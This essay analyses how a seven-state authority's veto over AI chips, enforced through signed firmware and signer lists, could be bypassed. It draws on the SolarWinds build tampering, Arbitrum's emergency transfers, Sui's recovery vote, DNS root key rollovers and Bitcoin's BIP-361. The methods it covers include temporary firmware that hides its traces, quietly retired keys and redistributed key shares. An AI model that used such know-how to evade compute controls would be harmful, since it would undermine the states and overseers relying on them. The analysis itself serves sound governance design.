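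The intruders got into SolarWinds' build system and altered the code after the programmers had finished it but before the company signed it, so the updates carried SolarWinds' genuine signature. The source code in the repository was unchanged, and a reviewer who read every line would not have found the alteration. Customers could verify that SolarWinds had signed the file, but they could not tell that it differed from what the programmers had written.

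The altered updates went undetected for about nine months. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. Customers who had put off updating, against the usual security advice, were safe from it.

More signatures would not have helped by themselves. Suppose an authority requires five of seven states to sign each firmware release, and the vendor's build system supplies the file to all seven. An intruder in that system would get five genuine signatures on altered code. Bybit's signers similarly approved an instruction prepared by a tampered web page. The states' signatures become separate checks only if each state compiles the source code itself and compares the result with the vendor's file. This requires access to the vendor's source code and a build process that produces exactly the same file every time. Each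 state also needs its own engineers to do the work, because a government that signs whatever an ally's engineers have cleared in effect gives that ally a second vote.

Orion is an imperfect comparison because it was a large commercial program with frequent releases, which one company reviewed. Firmware for a guarantee processor could be much smaller and change less often, and mutually suspicious governments would be looking for faults in it. But it would be a more valuable target than Orion, and states could not protect themselves for long by refusing updates, because flexHEG firmware expires. A state unsure of a new release would have to finish inspecting it before its chips stopped working.

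### Emergency power: Arbitrum in April 2026

Some systems give a small group the right to change the code quickly, and the group uses it openly. Arbitrum One is a blockchain built on top of Ethereum to make transactions cheaper. Spending from an ordinary account on it requires that account's private key. Holders of a token called ARB govern the network as the Arbitrum DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), through votes recorded on a blockchain. A Security Council of twelve people handles emergencies. Any nine of them can upgrade the network's core contracts immediately, so blocking an upgrade takes four refusals.

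On 18 April 2026, thieves took tokens worth about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a financial service whose link between blockchains needed only one verifier to approve a message. They used most of the tokens as collateral to borrow ether (ETH), and 30,766 ETH, then worth about $71 million, ended up in an account on Arbitrum One. According to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026), preliminary findings pointed to Lazarus, the North Korean group that Rivas and colleagues blame for the Bybit theft.

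The council acted early on 21 April (GMT). Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the official notice, describes three steps. Messages from Ethereum enter Arbitrum One through a program called the Inbox contract, which normally identifies the true sender. The council first upgraded this contract to let itself send a message in someone else's name. It then sent one in the name of the thieves' account, transferring the ETH to a holding address. Finally, it restored the original contract. The three steps were atomic, meaning that either all of them took effect or none did.

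The thieves' private key still worked, but the account it controlled was now almost empty. Any transactions they had already signed may also have become useless. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-written news report that summarises a technical analysis, explains that a forced transfer uses up the account's next serial number, which invalidates anything the holder has already signed under that number. If a member state signed a year's operating licences in advance as insurance, an update could similarly void them all.

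Basis Desk adds that the standard query for checking the Inbox contract's current code showed no lasting change, because the original code was back before the transaction ended. The upgrade was visible only in Ethereum's event log. Travers Smith notes that the whole sequence took place within a single Ethereum block and that users had no warning.

#### The defence and the objection

Supporters pointed out that the money was stolen, that the thieves were about to move it and that no other user lost anything. A council member said the decision followed "countless hours of debates", and law enforcement had supplied information about the thieves' identity. The council published what it had done and left it to a DAO vote to decide where the ETH should go. In a reply to the Arbitrum Foundation notice, Robby Greenfield, a commentator on blockchain governance, contrasted the council's speed with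 that of Aave, a lending service affected by the same theft. Aave's voting process was too slow to adjust its risk settings while about $8 billion was exposed.

Greenfield still thought the power itself needed scrutiny. The council had shown that it could impersonate any address, and nothing limited that ability to recovering stolen money. Other participants asked who may request such an action, what evidence the council needs and whether the authorities had been involved. One of them approved of the freeze but objected that the council had published no criteria for using the power. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds* reports that critics also worry that, if the council can freeze Lazarus's money, someone could later compel it to freeze anyone's.

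Another reply defended the action as a good example of emergency power "with clearly scoped limits". The council did use its power narrowly on 21 April, but only because its members chose to restrain themselves. The promise to wait for a DAO vote also depends on their restraint. Nine members can upgrade the Inbox contract at any time, so they could move the ETH out of the holding address by the same method that put it there.

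#### What happened to the money

Taking the ETH required one transaction. Aave Labs' *Approve Release of Frozen ETH* (2026), a proposal by Aave's developers and four partners to compensate Kelp's users with the money, estimated that releasing it through the ordinary procedure would take about 49 days. That allowed a week for discussion, a week for a preliminary poll, three days before the formal vote, 14 days of voting and at least 18 days of waiting periods afterwards. The preliminary poll closed on 7 May with 91% of the votes in favour and nearly all the rest abstentions.

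By then, people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea had claimed the money. Their lawyers served a restraining notice on Arbitrum DAO on 1 May. DL News reports that the creditors included relatives of a South Korean minister whom North Korean agents abducted in 2000, and that they had won $330 million in an American court in 2015. The creditors argued that if the thieves were North Korean, the ETH was North Korean property that they could seize.

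Aave's American company asked a federal court in New York to cancel the notice. The court postponed its decision on who was entitled to the ETH, but on 8 May the judge allowed the DAO to vote on sending it to the company, provided that the restraint still applied after the transfer. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), the amended proposal, therefore changed the recipient from a shared account that needed three of four signatures to a wallet that Aave's company controlled alone.

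L2BEAT, a research group that votes in the DAO, supported the amended plan. In the discussion of *[Constitutional] AIP*, its governance team denied that the episode set a precedent or that the court had compelled the DAO to act. The order permitted the transfer without requiring it. But according to the proposal's text, the order "forces a modification", and the only alternative on the ballot was to leave the money where it was. Before April, a creditor of North Korea would have gained little by serving papers on Arbitrum DAO, but the DAO became worth suing once the council had shown that it could move the money.

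Unlike the emergency action in April, the public vote let delegates check the code. One delegate compared the amounts in the proposal's text and the code and found a difference of 0.05 ETH, or roughly a hundred dollars. Another explained that the difference probably covered the transaction fee, since the release also needed a transfer without a key holder's signature. In April, unnamed contributors had prepared the code, and only the council had checked it before signing.

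#### The second use

Six months later, on 30 October 2026, the council used the same method to take 8,426 ETH and about 74.6 million ARB from an account linked to a theft from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. Binance asked the DAO to return the assets. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported on 3 December that enough votes had come in for a valid result. Voting was due to close the next day, followed by a delay of at least 18 days. The article also mentioned a court injunction from Abu Dhabi's financial centre. To release the assets, the DAO would have to temporarily upgrade the Inbox contract again.

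The council's first action made the second easier to justify, because the procedure had been tested and the public had mostly approved. L2BEAT's assurance about precedent therefore looks weak in hindsight. Still, the council had good reasons for acting both times, and its response to a second theft hardly proves that it will abuse its power.

The council also uses its power for routine repairs. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes a software fault that the council fixed on 13 October 2025, about two hours after the foundation raised the alarm. Another foundation notice, dated 24 May 2026, describes a flaw in the contract that imposes waiting periods on ordinary governance decisions. The council repaired it in under three days. Under the 49-day procedure, both faults would have gone unfixed for weeks, and anyone who read the proposals to fix them could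 have found them.

### An open vote: Sui in May 2025

Sui, another blockchain, recovered stolen money more publicly. In May 2025 thieves attacked Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui, and about $162 million of the stolen money remained in two Sui accounts. Companies and individuals called validators run the computers that process Sui's transactions. Holders of the SUI currency assign their coins, called stake, to validators they favour, and a validator with more stake has more voting weight. The validators first froze the two accounts by refusing to process transactions from them.

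Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* describes how validators voted on a software upgrade, requested by Cetus, that would move the money without the account holders' signatures. The vote opened on 27 May and could last seven days, or end after two if the outcome was certain. To pass, the proposal needed more than half of all stake to vote yes or no, and more yes than no. The Sui Foundation excluded its own stake. Holders who disagreed with their validator could move their coins to another during the vote. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote closed early.

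The upgrade was also narrower than Arbitrum's. It let a named address act for each of the two accounts in only one transaction, identified by its hash. The money would go to a trust account that needed four of six signatures, with Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the security auditor OtterSec holding two keys each.

| | Arbitrum, April 2026 | Sui, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nine of 12 council members | Validators with 90.9% of stake |
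| Warning to users | None | A public vote of at least two days |
| Reach of the new code | Any sender | Two accounts, one transaction each |
| Destination | An address awaiting a DAO vote | A 4-of-6 trust account |

When the Sui vote began, the foundation had not settled the trust account's address and planned to publish the exact transactions later, so validators were approving a description of the code. A member state in that position should insist on seeing the final file before signing.

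Sui's procedure, like Arbitrum's, gave the account holders no veto. The old software required their signatures, but a large majority adopted new software that did not. The tight limits applied only to that upgrade, and the validators could approve another with wider limits. An open vote would still give a government in the minority at least two days' warning.

### What a member state might find afterwards

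Suppose the seven-state authority gives an emergency board the power to update firmware. One night the board installs a version that ignores the signer list, shuts down the chips in one member's data centre, and restores the approved version. When the member's inspectors check a chip the next morning, it correctly reports that it is running exactly the checking code their government signed.

The board could not do this as neatly as Arbitrum's council. Thousands of chips cannot all change in one indivisible step, and most would have to restart. Rollback protection would also stop the board from reinstalling the old release. The board could sign the old code again under a higher version number, but an inspector who had written down the previous number would notice the jump. A program that ran only from temporary memory, like the one the FBI wanted from Apple, could avoid changing the version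 number.

Restoring the original code does not undo changes to assets or stored data. On Arbitrum, the Inbox contract went back to its original code, but the ETH stayed at its new address. On a chip, temporary firmware could replace one state's public key in the signer list before the board restored the approved firmware. If that state's inspectors compared only the code with the approved version, they would find a match, even though their government's signature no longer counted. They would also have to check the stored data, and to learn what had happened in between, they would need a record that the board could not edit. Ethereum provides one because thousands of computers keep copies of its event log. A chip's firmware writes the chip's own log, so the board's temporary firmware could put false entries in it.

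The first use of such a power would probably be popular. Suppose a criminal group takes over a data centre and starts training a dangerous model, and the host government is too slow or too embarrassed to sign a shutdown order. The board bypasses the signatures, the training stops and most members are relieved. A year later, intelligence reports suggest that another member is hiding a large training run. The evidence is weaker and the member denies it, but the board now has working firmware, staff who have used it and a successful case to cite. Three states that could have blocked the order on the command path would instead have to win an argument about whether this is an emergency, possibly after the shutdown.

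The composition of the board would then matter more than the 5-of-7 rule. If the board copied Arbitrum's council, with twelve members and a threshold of nine, a state would need four reliable allies on it to be sure of blocking an update, or three if one of its own officials had a seat. Legal compulsion could also become possible again, because a government with nine board members in its territory could seek a court order against each of them, much as North Korea's creditors went to court once Arbitrum had assets they could seize.

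Without emergency updates, attackers could exploit known flaws while seven governments deliberated. Sui's upgrade suggests a compromise, in which each emergency release specifies the devices and the exact action it permits and can do nothing else. But the chip has to enforce that limit with code the board can't replace. Otherwise, the limit is only a promise, like the Arbitrum council's promise to wait for a vote.

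## How a member's key can be retired without an open decision

Key retirement means any change after which a member's key still exists but its signature no longer counts. It can remove a state's veto while the approved checking code stays in place, because that code relies on stored data: a signer list, expiry dates and a threshold. This is less noticeable than an emergency board overriding the members' signatures, which requires running new code on the chips and gives an inspector some chance of finding traces of it.

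The following account of how members of an AI authority could lose their vetoes is inferred from the internet's domain name system, whose operators have retired keys in public, and from a proposal to retire old keys in Bitcoin.

### Taking a key out of use

Under the 5-of-7 rule, deleting one state's key has the same effect as that state refusing every command, because a command still needs five signatures. The state loses its veto when someone lowers the threshold to four to suit the smaller membership or gives the vacant place to another key holder, and either change can look like routine maintenance. If the rule requires every listed approver to sign, as in the basic flexHEG arrangement, deleting the key is enough to remove the veto, because the number of required signatures automatically falls from seven to six.

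The simplest way to delete a member's key is to leave it out at a routine rotation. An authority would have to replace its members' keys from time to time, since the hardware security modules that hold them age and the officials who know how to use them move on. Its staff would collect new public keys from the seven capitals and write a new signer list. If one state's key arrives late, or somebody leaves it off the list, the state's old key is retired with all the others and not replaced, without anyone having to propose expelling the state.

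Expiry can retire a key without a new list. The authority has a good reason to set an end date, because it limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but a state whose renewal is lost also loses its key on that date. The chips keep running without that member, whereas they stop when flexHEG firmware expires. Several lapsed keys can also become an argument for a lower threshold. If three of the seven keys expire during a quarrel over membership fees, the other four members cannot supply the required five signatures, and whoever controls the update path can fairly say that the threshold must fall to three. After the quarrel ends and the three states renew, blocking a command takes five refusals instead of three, unless someone restores the old threshold.

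A revocation is harder to contest when the stated reason is that the key was compromised. The authority has to cancel a stolen key before the thief uses it, which leaves little time for an inquiry, and the evidence may come from an intelligence agency that won't share it. The state can't prove that its key is secure, because no test can show that nobody has copied a private key. It can generate a new key within the hour, but someone else decides when to add it to the list of valid keys. A suspension "pending investigation" can therefore stop the state from vetoing a shutdown, even if the suspension ends as soon as the shutdown has happened.

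A change of signature algorithm retires every old key at once. Signature schemes rest on mathematical problems that someone may one day solve, so the authority must be able to move to a new scheme. After the move, the chips reject signatures made under the old one. All members face the same deadline for replacing their keys, but a state with few cryptographers, or one that export controls prevent from buying suitable hardware security modules, is more likely to miss it.

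The method that is hardest to notice is redistributing key shares, which is possible in threshold schemes, where the states hold shares of a single private key. In Shamir's Secret Sharing, the secret s is the value at zero of a random polynomial f of degree k−1, and state i holds the number f(i). With k = 5, any five of the seven states can recover s, choose a new random polynomial g with g(0) = s, and give values of g to a new committee. A state outside the committee still has f(i), but it cannot combine f(i) with values of g. It would need four other old shares, which their holders may have destroyed. The five could already issue commands together, but if the new committee has a threshold of three, any three of them can issue commands. The public key on the chips never changes, so an inspector who compared the chips' stored data before and after would find no difference.

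### Keeping the key and losing the vote

The remaining methods leave the state's signature valid but make it easier for others to do without it.

Lowering the signature threshold for all decisions weakens every member at once and would probably attract attention, so an exception is easier to pass. The members might agree that a suspension of up to 72 hours needs only three signatures, since nobody wants a slow response to an accident. If the authority can renew the suspension every three days, three states can keep a data centre off indefinitely without meeting the 5-of-7 rule for permanent shutdowns.

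Adding key holders has the same effect without changing k. With seven members and a threshold of five, blocking a command takes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 refusals. Suppose the authority admits six more states, gives each a key and leaves the threshold at five. The founders' keys still work as before and the treaty still requires five signatures, but blocking a command now takes 13 − 5 + 1 = 9 refusals. Even if all seven founders refuse, the six newcomers can supply the five signatures needed.

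To keep the blocking number at three, the members would have to raise the threshold to 11. If the treaty instead required five-sevenths of the members, rounded up, the threshold would be 10 and the blocking number four. That still dilutes each founder's vote, but only about as much as enlargement normally does. The damage comes from writing the threshold as a fixed number and then adding members, which a drafter could do without bad intent.

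A rule that counts silence as consent changes neither n nor k. Under it, a command takes effect after perhaps 48 hours unless three states send signed objections. Three states can still block the command, but each must now object in time. If an official is on leave, an HSM fails or a message goes to the wrong inbox, the state counts as approving. The chip also cannot distinguish an absence of objections from objections that someone withheld along the route. The authority would have a fair reason for such a rule, because otherwise a member that fails to answer can paralyse it.

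| Method | What changes | What the member still holds | What it could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission at rotation | The new signer list lacks its key | A working key from the old list | A gap in the new list |
| Expiry without renewal | The key's end date passes | A working key with a past date | The date, or a missing receipt for its renewal |
| Revocation | An entry marks the key as compromised | The key, perhaps still secret | A notice, possibly after the event |
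| New algorithm | Chips reject the old kind of signature | A key of the old kind | A migration deadline |
| New key shares | A new committee divides the same private key | An old share | Nothing on the chip, but requests to sign stop coming |
| Lower threshold | k falls, perhaps only for some commands | A key that still counts | Commands that pass with fewer signatures |
| Added key holders | n rises while k stays the same | A key that still counts | New names on the signer list |
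| Silence as consent | A missing answer no longer blocks | A key that still counts | Commands that take effect without its reply |

### The DNS root key

When someone types a web address, a server called a resolver looks up the matching numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers so that resolvers can detect forgeries. The chain of signatures starts with the key signing key (KSK) of the root zone, the top-level directory of the DNS. Every resolver that checks signatures stores the public half of this key as a "trust anchor", much as a chip in a keyed authority would store a signer list. ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) warned network operators that if their resolvers lacked the new key on the day of a change, their users would lose internet access.

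ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, controls the private half through an affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which runs the registries known as IANA.

#### Who holds the cards and keys

Hardware security modules at two guarded sites in the United States hold the private root key. About four times a year, staff switch one on at a ceremony and use the key to sign the working keys that Verisign, an American company, uses to sign the root zone during the next quarter. ICANN and Verisign staff attend along with external auditors and volunteers from the internet's technical community, partly so that everyone can witness the process (CircleID, 2023).

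The volunteers have two roles. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 cryptographic officers, seven for each site, from 13 countries including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. Each officer keeps the key to a safe deposit box at their site that holds smart cards for the HSMs. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), activating an HSM takes three of the site's seven officers. Another seven volunteers are recovery key share holders, any five of whom can use their smart cards to unlock an encrypted backup of the root key. Each share holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. None of the 21 volunteers may be affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign.

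These people are closer to witnesses than to veto holders. If five of a site's officers stayed home, the remaining two could not activate the HSM, but the policy requires emergency procedures for that situation. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* allows IANA to dismiss an officer who does not attend a ceremony for a year and to retire one who has served for more than five years. IANA chooses the timing, but it replaces at most one officer for long service per regular ceremony.

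IANA also redistributes key shares, and anyone can look up which holders left and who replaced them. Its public log, *Root KSK Ceremonies*, records that on 25 April 2024 it replaced two recovery share holders and reissued the recovery cards.

#### The 2026 change of key

IANA generated the root key KSK-2024 the day after it reissued those cards. The public half appeared in IANA's trust anchor file in July 2024, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, and in the root zone on 11 January 2025. Resolvers with automatic updates then began a 30-day wait. If a resolver receives a new key throughout that period, in a list signed by the current key, it adds the new key to its trust anchors. Most resolvers therefore trusted KSK-2024 from about 10 February 2025, some 20 months before its first signature, due on 11 October 2026.

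The change took place on that date. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists KSK-2024 as having signed the root zone since 11 October. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement four days later that the switch had gone as planned, though some systems were reportedly affected. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in a German newsletter, confirmed the new signature by querying the root zone directly. It also found isolated failures. One administrator reported that mail had piled up on servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system, and an Asus router's firmware apparently included only the old key.

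| Step | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| IANA generates the new key | 27 October 2016 | 26 April 2024 |
| The new key starts signing | 11 October 2018 | 11 October 2026 |
| IANA revokes the old key | 11 January 2019 | Due 11 January 2027 |
| The old key leaves the root zone | 22 March 2019 | Due 22 March 2027 |
| Staff start deleting the old private key | May 2019 | Due 29 April 2027 |

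The first change was planned for a year earlier. Wessels and Arends (2026) recall in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that in 2017 a small group of resolvers sent signals about which keys they trusted, and some seemed to lack the new one. Although the data were noisy and partly contradictory, Verisign and ICANN postponed the change and used the time to contact resolver operators and software developers who had not added the new key. An authority under pressure to act might not wait a year because of ambiguous data.

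Another key, KSK-2023, never signed the root zone. IANA generated it in April 2023 and copied it to the second site in July. But the manufacturer was ending support for the HSMs, and the key would have outlived the supported life of the hardware that protected it. IANA moved to HSMs from a different vendor, Thales, and generated KSK-2024 instead. It also had to change its key management policy, which now accepts HSMs with either the highest FIPS 140 level under the older version of the standard or the second-highest under the newer one. In 2026 the staff destroyed four of the older devices at two ceremonies. IANA thus retired a key before its first use and revised its security policy because of a supplier's product cycle, although nobody had wanted to take power from anyone.

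#### Emergency revocation

The procedure is faster in an emergency. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) applies when the private key is lost or compromised, or when there is a "reduction in the trustworthiness of the security" of the key. Suspicion of compromise is enough to start the process. A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives makes the decision and PTI's executives approve the action plan, but the volunteers have no vote. If the staff cannot hold a ceremony in time, they can create an interim key within 48 hours by "the best available means". Resolver operators would still get at least 30 days' notice before they had to depend on the new key.

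That is a reasonable plan for a single key that belongs to the operator. In an AI authority, a similar committee would be judging whether a member's key was still trustworthy, and some of its members might want that state to lose its veto. DNSSEC has a partial safeguard against this, because a resolver automatically revokes a key only if that key signed the revocation. IANA therefore could not revoke a lost key in this way. If chips followed the same rule, the other members could not revoke a state's key by alleging a theft. But a state that had really lost its key could not revoke it either, and a thief who stole a state's key could use it to sign its revocation.

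No one lost control in the DNS changes, either, because ICANN held both the old key and the new one. The smooth handover in October is therefore good evidence that an operator can retire a key in public, but only weak evidence of what would happen if a member objected. Wessels and Arends report that in July 2026, seven years after the 2010 key was revoked, about 3.5% of the resolvers that send these signals still had it. Chips that had spent time in storage might similarly keep an old signer list, so a state's signature could count in one data centre but not another.

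### Retirement by algorithm change

The DNS root will also soon need a new kind of key. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarises a public consultation on moving from RSA, the signature algorithm the root has used since 2010, to the newer ECDSA P-256. Both keys would appear in the root zone for about two years before IANA revoked the old one. Domain Brief expects the new key in 2027 and the end of the RSA key in 2029.

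ICANN's security advisory committee saw no technical reason for such a long overlap, given the 30-day wait. ICANN replied that many resolvers get new keys through manual edits or software releases, which can take years. Other commenters wanted ICANN to keep publishing the revoked key until measurements showed that few resolvers relied on it. ICANN rejected that because signals of reliance had dropped and then gradually risen again during the previous change. It made no structural changes to the plan, but agreed to publish criteria for extending a phase.

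Seven months later, the choice of algorithm looked less safe. On 2 December 2026, American cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. As Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026), the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

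The agencies did not name a broken algorithm. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes from the wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the NSA's earlier guidance already favoured the alternatives that Valsorda treats as a clue. Hurst, one of IANA's backup representatives, adds that the public text cannot settle the question. A member of a keyed authority could likewise face a deadline for replacing its key without access to the evidence that prompted the deadline.

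#### Bitcoin's BIP-361

Computers called nodes check the signature on every Bitcoin payment. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out a private key from its public key. In *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* (BIP-361), Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 34% of all bitcoin had a public key visible on the blockchain on 1 March 2026. Their draft would make nodes reject payments that carry only this vulnerable type of signature.

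Phase A of the plan would begin 160,000 blocks, or about three years, after activation. Nodes would then reject payments to old-style addresses, although owners could still move coins out of them to new ones. Phase B, two years later, would require an old signature to come with an additional proof that a quantum thief could not produce. For example, many wallets derive their keys from a secret seed, and an owner could prove knowledge of the seed without revealing it.

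Lopp and colleagues argue that waiting is riskier than setting a deadline. Thieves could collect private keys in secret and use them months later, so the first visible theft might come long after the first successful attack. Bitcoin's users also take years to adopt a change, and a fixed date would give exchanges and wallet makers a reason to start. The proposal favours letting nobody take the exposed coins over slowing the thefts down or letting anyone with a quantum computer take them.

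The obvious objection is that the rule confiscates coins. An owner who is in prison, has lost touch with the news or has left the coins to a child could have a working key when Phase B begins and be unable to spend. Lopp and colleagues partly concede this. They write that the restriction would be "at most mildly confiscatory" if rescue proofs can cover most of the supply, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much they can cover. They do not think a rescue proof is currently possible for some of the oldest coins, because the owners know nothing that a quantum thief could not also learn, and they support a separate scheme for those coins. They also list the reduced supply from abandoned keys as a benefit, since lost coins make everyone else's worth slightly more. The people who decide whether to adopt the rule would therefore gain a little from each owner who missed the deadline.

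BIP-361 remains a draft, and it depends on a post-quantum signature scheme that Bitcoin does not yet have. On 3 December, the day after the American announcement, nine developers signed the *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields and colleagues, 2026). They plan to draft proposals for new signatures by the end of January 2027 and leave adoption to users. They said they knew of no concrete attack and had no private information, but thought it was time to act.

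An AI authority could make almost the same security argument, that chips should stop accepting a weak algorithm because an outsider who forged signatures could switch off data centres. But the authority would have a much weaker case for shutting out key owners who miss the deadline, because its staff can telephone all seven member governments. Bitcoin's developers have no way to contact millions of anonymous holders, some of whom are dead. If a member's old key stopped working before its new one started, the authority's staff would have either failed to help that member or decided not to.

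### Why a dead key could go unnoticed

A state that rarely refuses to sign commands is unlikely to notice that its key no longer counts. The state whose key the staff deleted before lowering the threshold to four of the remaining six would see no difference when it signs, because the command still passes if at least four others sign. When it refuses, the result differs from the old rule only if exactly four of the other six sign. If each of them signs 95% of commands independently of the rest, the chance of that is 15 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05², or about 3%. At ten commands a year, such a split would occur about once in three years, and the state would learn something only if it had also refused to sign that command. Governments vote in blocs, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Unless the state deliberately refuses a command as a test, the first clear sign that its key has been disabled may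 be a shutdown it thought it had blocked.

None of these steps would look suspicious on its own. HSMs reach the end of their support, keys leak, and the December announcement is a legitimate reason to replace an algorithm quickly. An official who wanted to weaken a particular member could wait for one of these occasions and then just process that member's paperwork slowly. The same result could also come about without such an official, through a missed email and a sensible adjustment to the threshold. The remaining members would have some reason not to complain, since they could then act without a member that might block them.

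Keys still need to change. A permanent key gives thieves unlimited time to steal it, ties the authority to ageing hardware and leaves it unable to respond if the algorithm fails. Replacing keys regularly also provides practice. IANA plans to replace the root key about every three years, partly so that software and procedures stay able to adopt a new one, and Hurst argues that operators should be able to change algorithms repeatedly without an outage.

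Rotation can also be public. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* directs readers to ceremony scripts, audit logs, photographs and independent audit reports, and the new root key appeared in the root zone 21 months before it was used. If an authority published its next signer list that far ahead, a government would have ample time to notice that its key was missing. Publication helps only if people read what is published, and ICANN's plan to change the algorithm at the root of the internet's naming system drew only 12 submissions. But a foreign ministry has a stronger reason to check a signer list for its own country's name than most internet users have to study technical details such as key lengths.

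Advance notice works best against omission, expiry and added key holders, because each shows up on a public list. It works less well against redistributed shares, which leave the published key unchanged, and least well against an emergency revocation, where the authority has a good reason not to wait. An overlap rule would help with planned changes by keeping a state's old key valid until the state had signed a test message with its new one and the chips had accepted it. In an emergency, the members would have to choose between leaving a possibly stolen key in force and suspending a state's veto on evidence that the state may not see. If they suspended the veto, they could freeze all non-urgent commands until the state had a working replacement key, so that nobody gained from prolonging the suspension.

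## Replacing the hardware that enforces the veto

A state worried about firmware updates and edited signer lists could ask for a check that no software can change. Manufacturers can provide one by building the members' public keys into a chip's circuitry. The check then lasts as long as the chip is in use, which is a few years for AI chips. The next generation of chips will have its own root of trust and list of keys, and someone will have to decide which states' keys to include.

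### Keys built into the circuit

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes such a design. Thousands of small "security blocks" would sit throughout an AI chip, each controlling a simple operation that the chip cannot work without, such as addition. A block sends out a random number and keeps working only if it receives a signed licence for that number. Petrie would hardwire the public keys used to check the licences, because a factory that added them later might write the wrong ones, by mistake or on purpose. Petrie leaves open who would hold the private keys, but mentions countries in an international agreement as one option.

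No update could remove a hardwired key from a chip already in service, but as with any permanent key, the only full repair for a bad one is a new chip. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, the family that Valsorda now suspects is unsafe at a common key length. Petrie recommends adding blocks that use other algorithms, so that breaking one algorithm would not unlock the chip.

Some of the additional blocks would also have a limited life. One version permanently alters a bit of memory each time it accepts a licence, and Petrie allows 2,000 bits, enough for daily licences over five years. Another stores 10,000 secret bits and requires 50 of them with each licence. After about 100 licences, or roughly five years on Petrie's assumptions, an eavesdropper could know half the bits. Guessing the rest of a licence would then take about a year.

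Chips usually become uncompetitive before they fail. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) notes that once an H100's electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for, the chip is worth almost nothing, whatever its book value. Others expect chips to last longer. Fortune (2025) reports that analysts at Alpine Macro think new software can improve even Nvidia's five-year-old A100. The states' own signing hardware ages too, as IANA found when the manufacturer of its hardware security modules ended support.

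### How fast one generation displaces another

Petrie and Aarne reached their estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for flexHEG by adding the lengths of two stages. Changing all the leading chip designs might take one to four years, though this is a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. After the new chips launch, the old generation would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. They took this second range from Epoch AI's data, and note that it would lengthen if growth in computing power slowed.

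The estimates above are for how soon keyed chips could replace unkeyed ones, but unkeyed chips could also replace keyed ones. The rest of this paragraph is inference from those figures. Suppose every frontier developer uses chips that check the signatures of seven states, and the manufacturer then launches a generation that checks none. At the same pace, the keyed chips would stop mattering for frontier work 2.7 to 3.9 years after the launch, so a veto that took nearly eight years to install could lose most of its effect in about half that time. The design stage might also be shorter, because leaving out a component is usually easier than inventing one. If the factory writes the signer list during assembly, as in flexHEG, it could drop one state's key without redesigning anything.

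Recent generations of AI chips have spread quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, made up 3% of the computing power of all installed Nvidia AI chips in the first quarter of 2023, 49% a year later, and 77% by the end of 2024. Their successors then overtook them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, a little over three years after its first sales.

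Total capacity is also growing so fast that old chips lose importance even if nobody switches them off. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate continued, and unkeyed chips supplied all the growth, keyed chips would fall to 38% of capacity after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. A real changeover would start more slowly, because factories need time to switch. But the calculation assumes that owners retire no keyed chips, and the share would fall faster if they did.

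Many of the old chips would stay in service, and a member's key would still work on them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, so chips remain in its fleet for several years while the fleet grows. A state that had joined the authority to protect its data centres from shutdown could still protect the old chips, but whoever controlled the new ones could switch those off. Members that had joined to restrain other countries' AI projects would lose their veto over most of the world's computing.

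### Who chooses the next list of keys

The flexHEG approvers can veto updates to existing chips, but new chips leave the factory with firmware, a signer list and a threshold already installed. The approvers therefore have no say over the next generation of chips unless a treaty or the manufacturer's own procedures give them one.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that member states would have to agree on which chips are powerful enough to need flexHEG, and keep renegotiating the limit as technology changed. The existing devices could not stop a country with its own chip industry from making powerful chips without flexHEG.

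Suppose the manufacturer's home government proposes to simplify key management by listing only the five members that buy the most chips in the next generation. The other two keep valid keys for the old generation, but they cannot block the change by withholding their signatures. Their bargaining power depends on what else they control. The Netherlands could threaten to hold back the machines that the Dutch company ASML sells to chip factories, but a member that only buys chips could withhold little except its orders.

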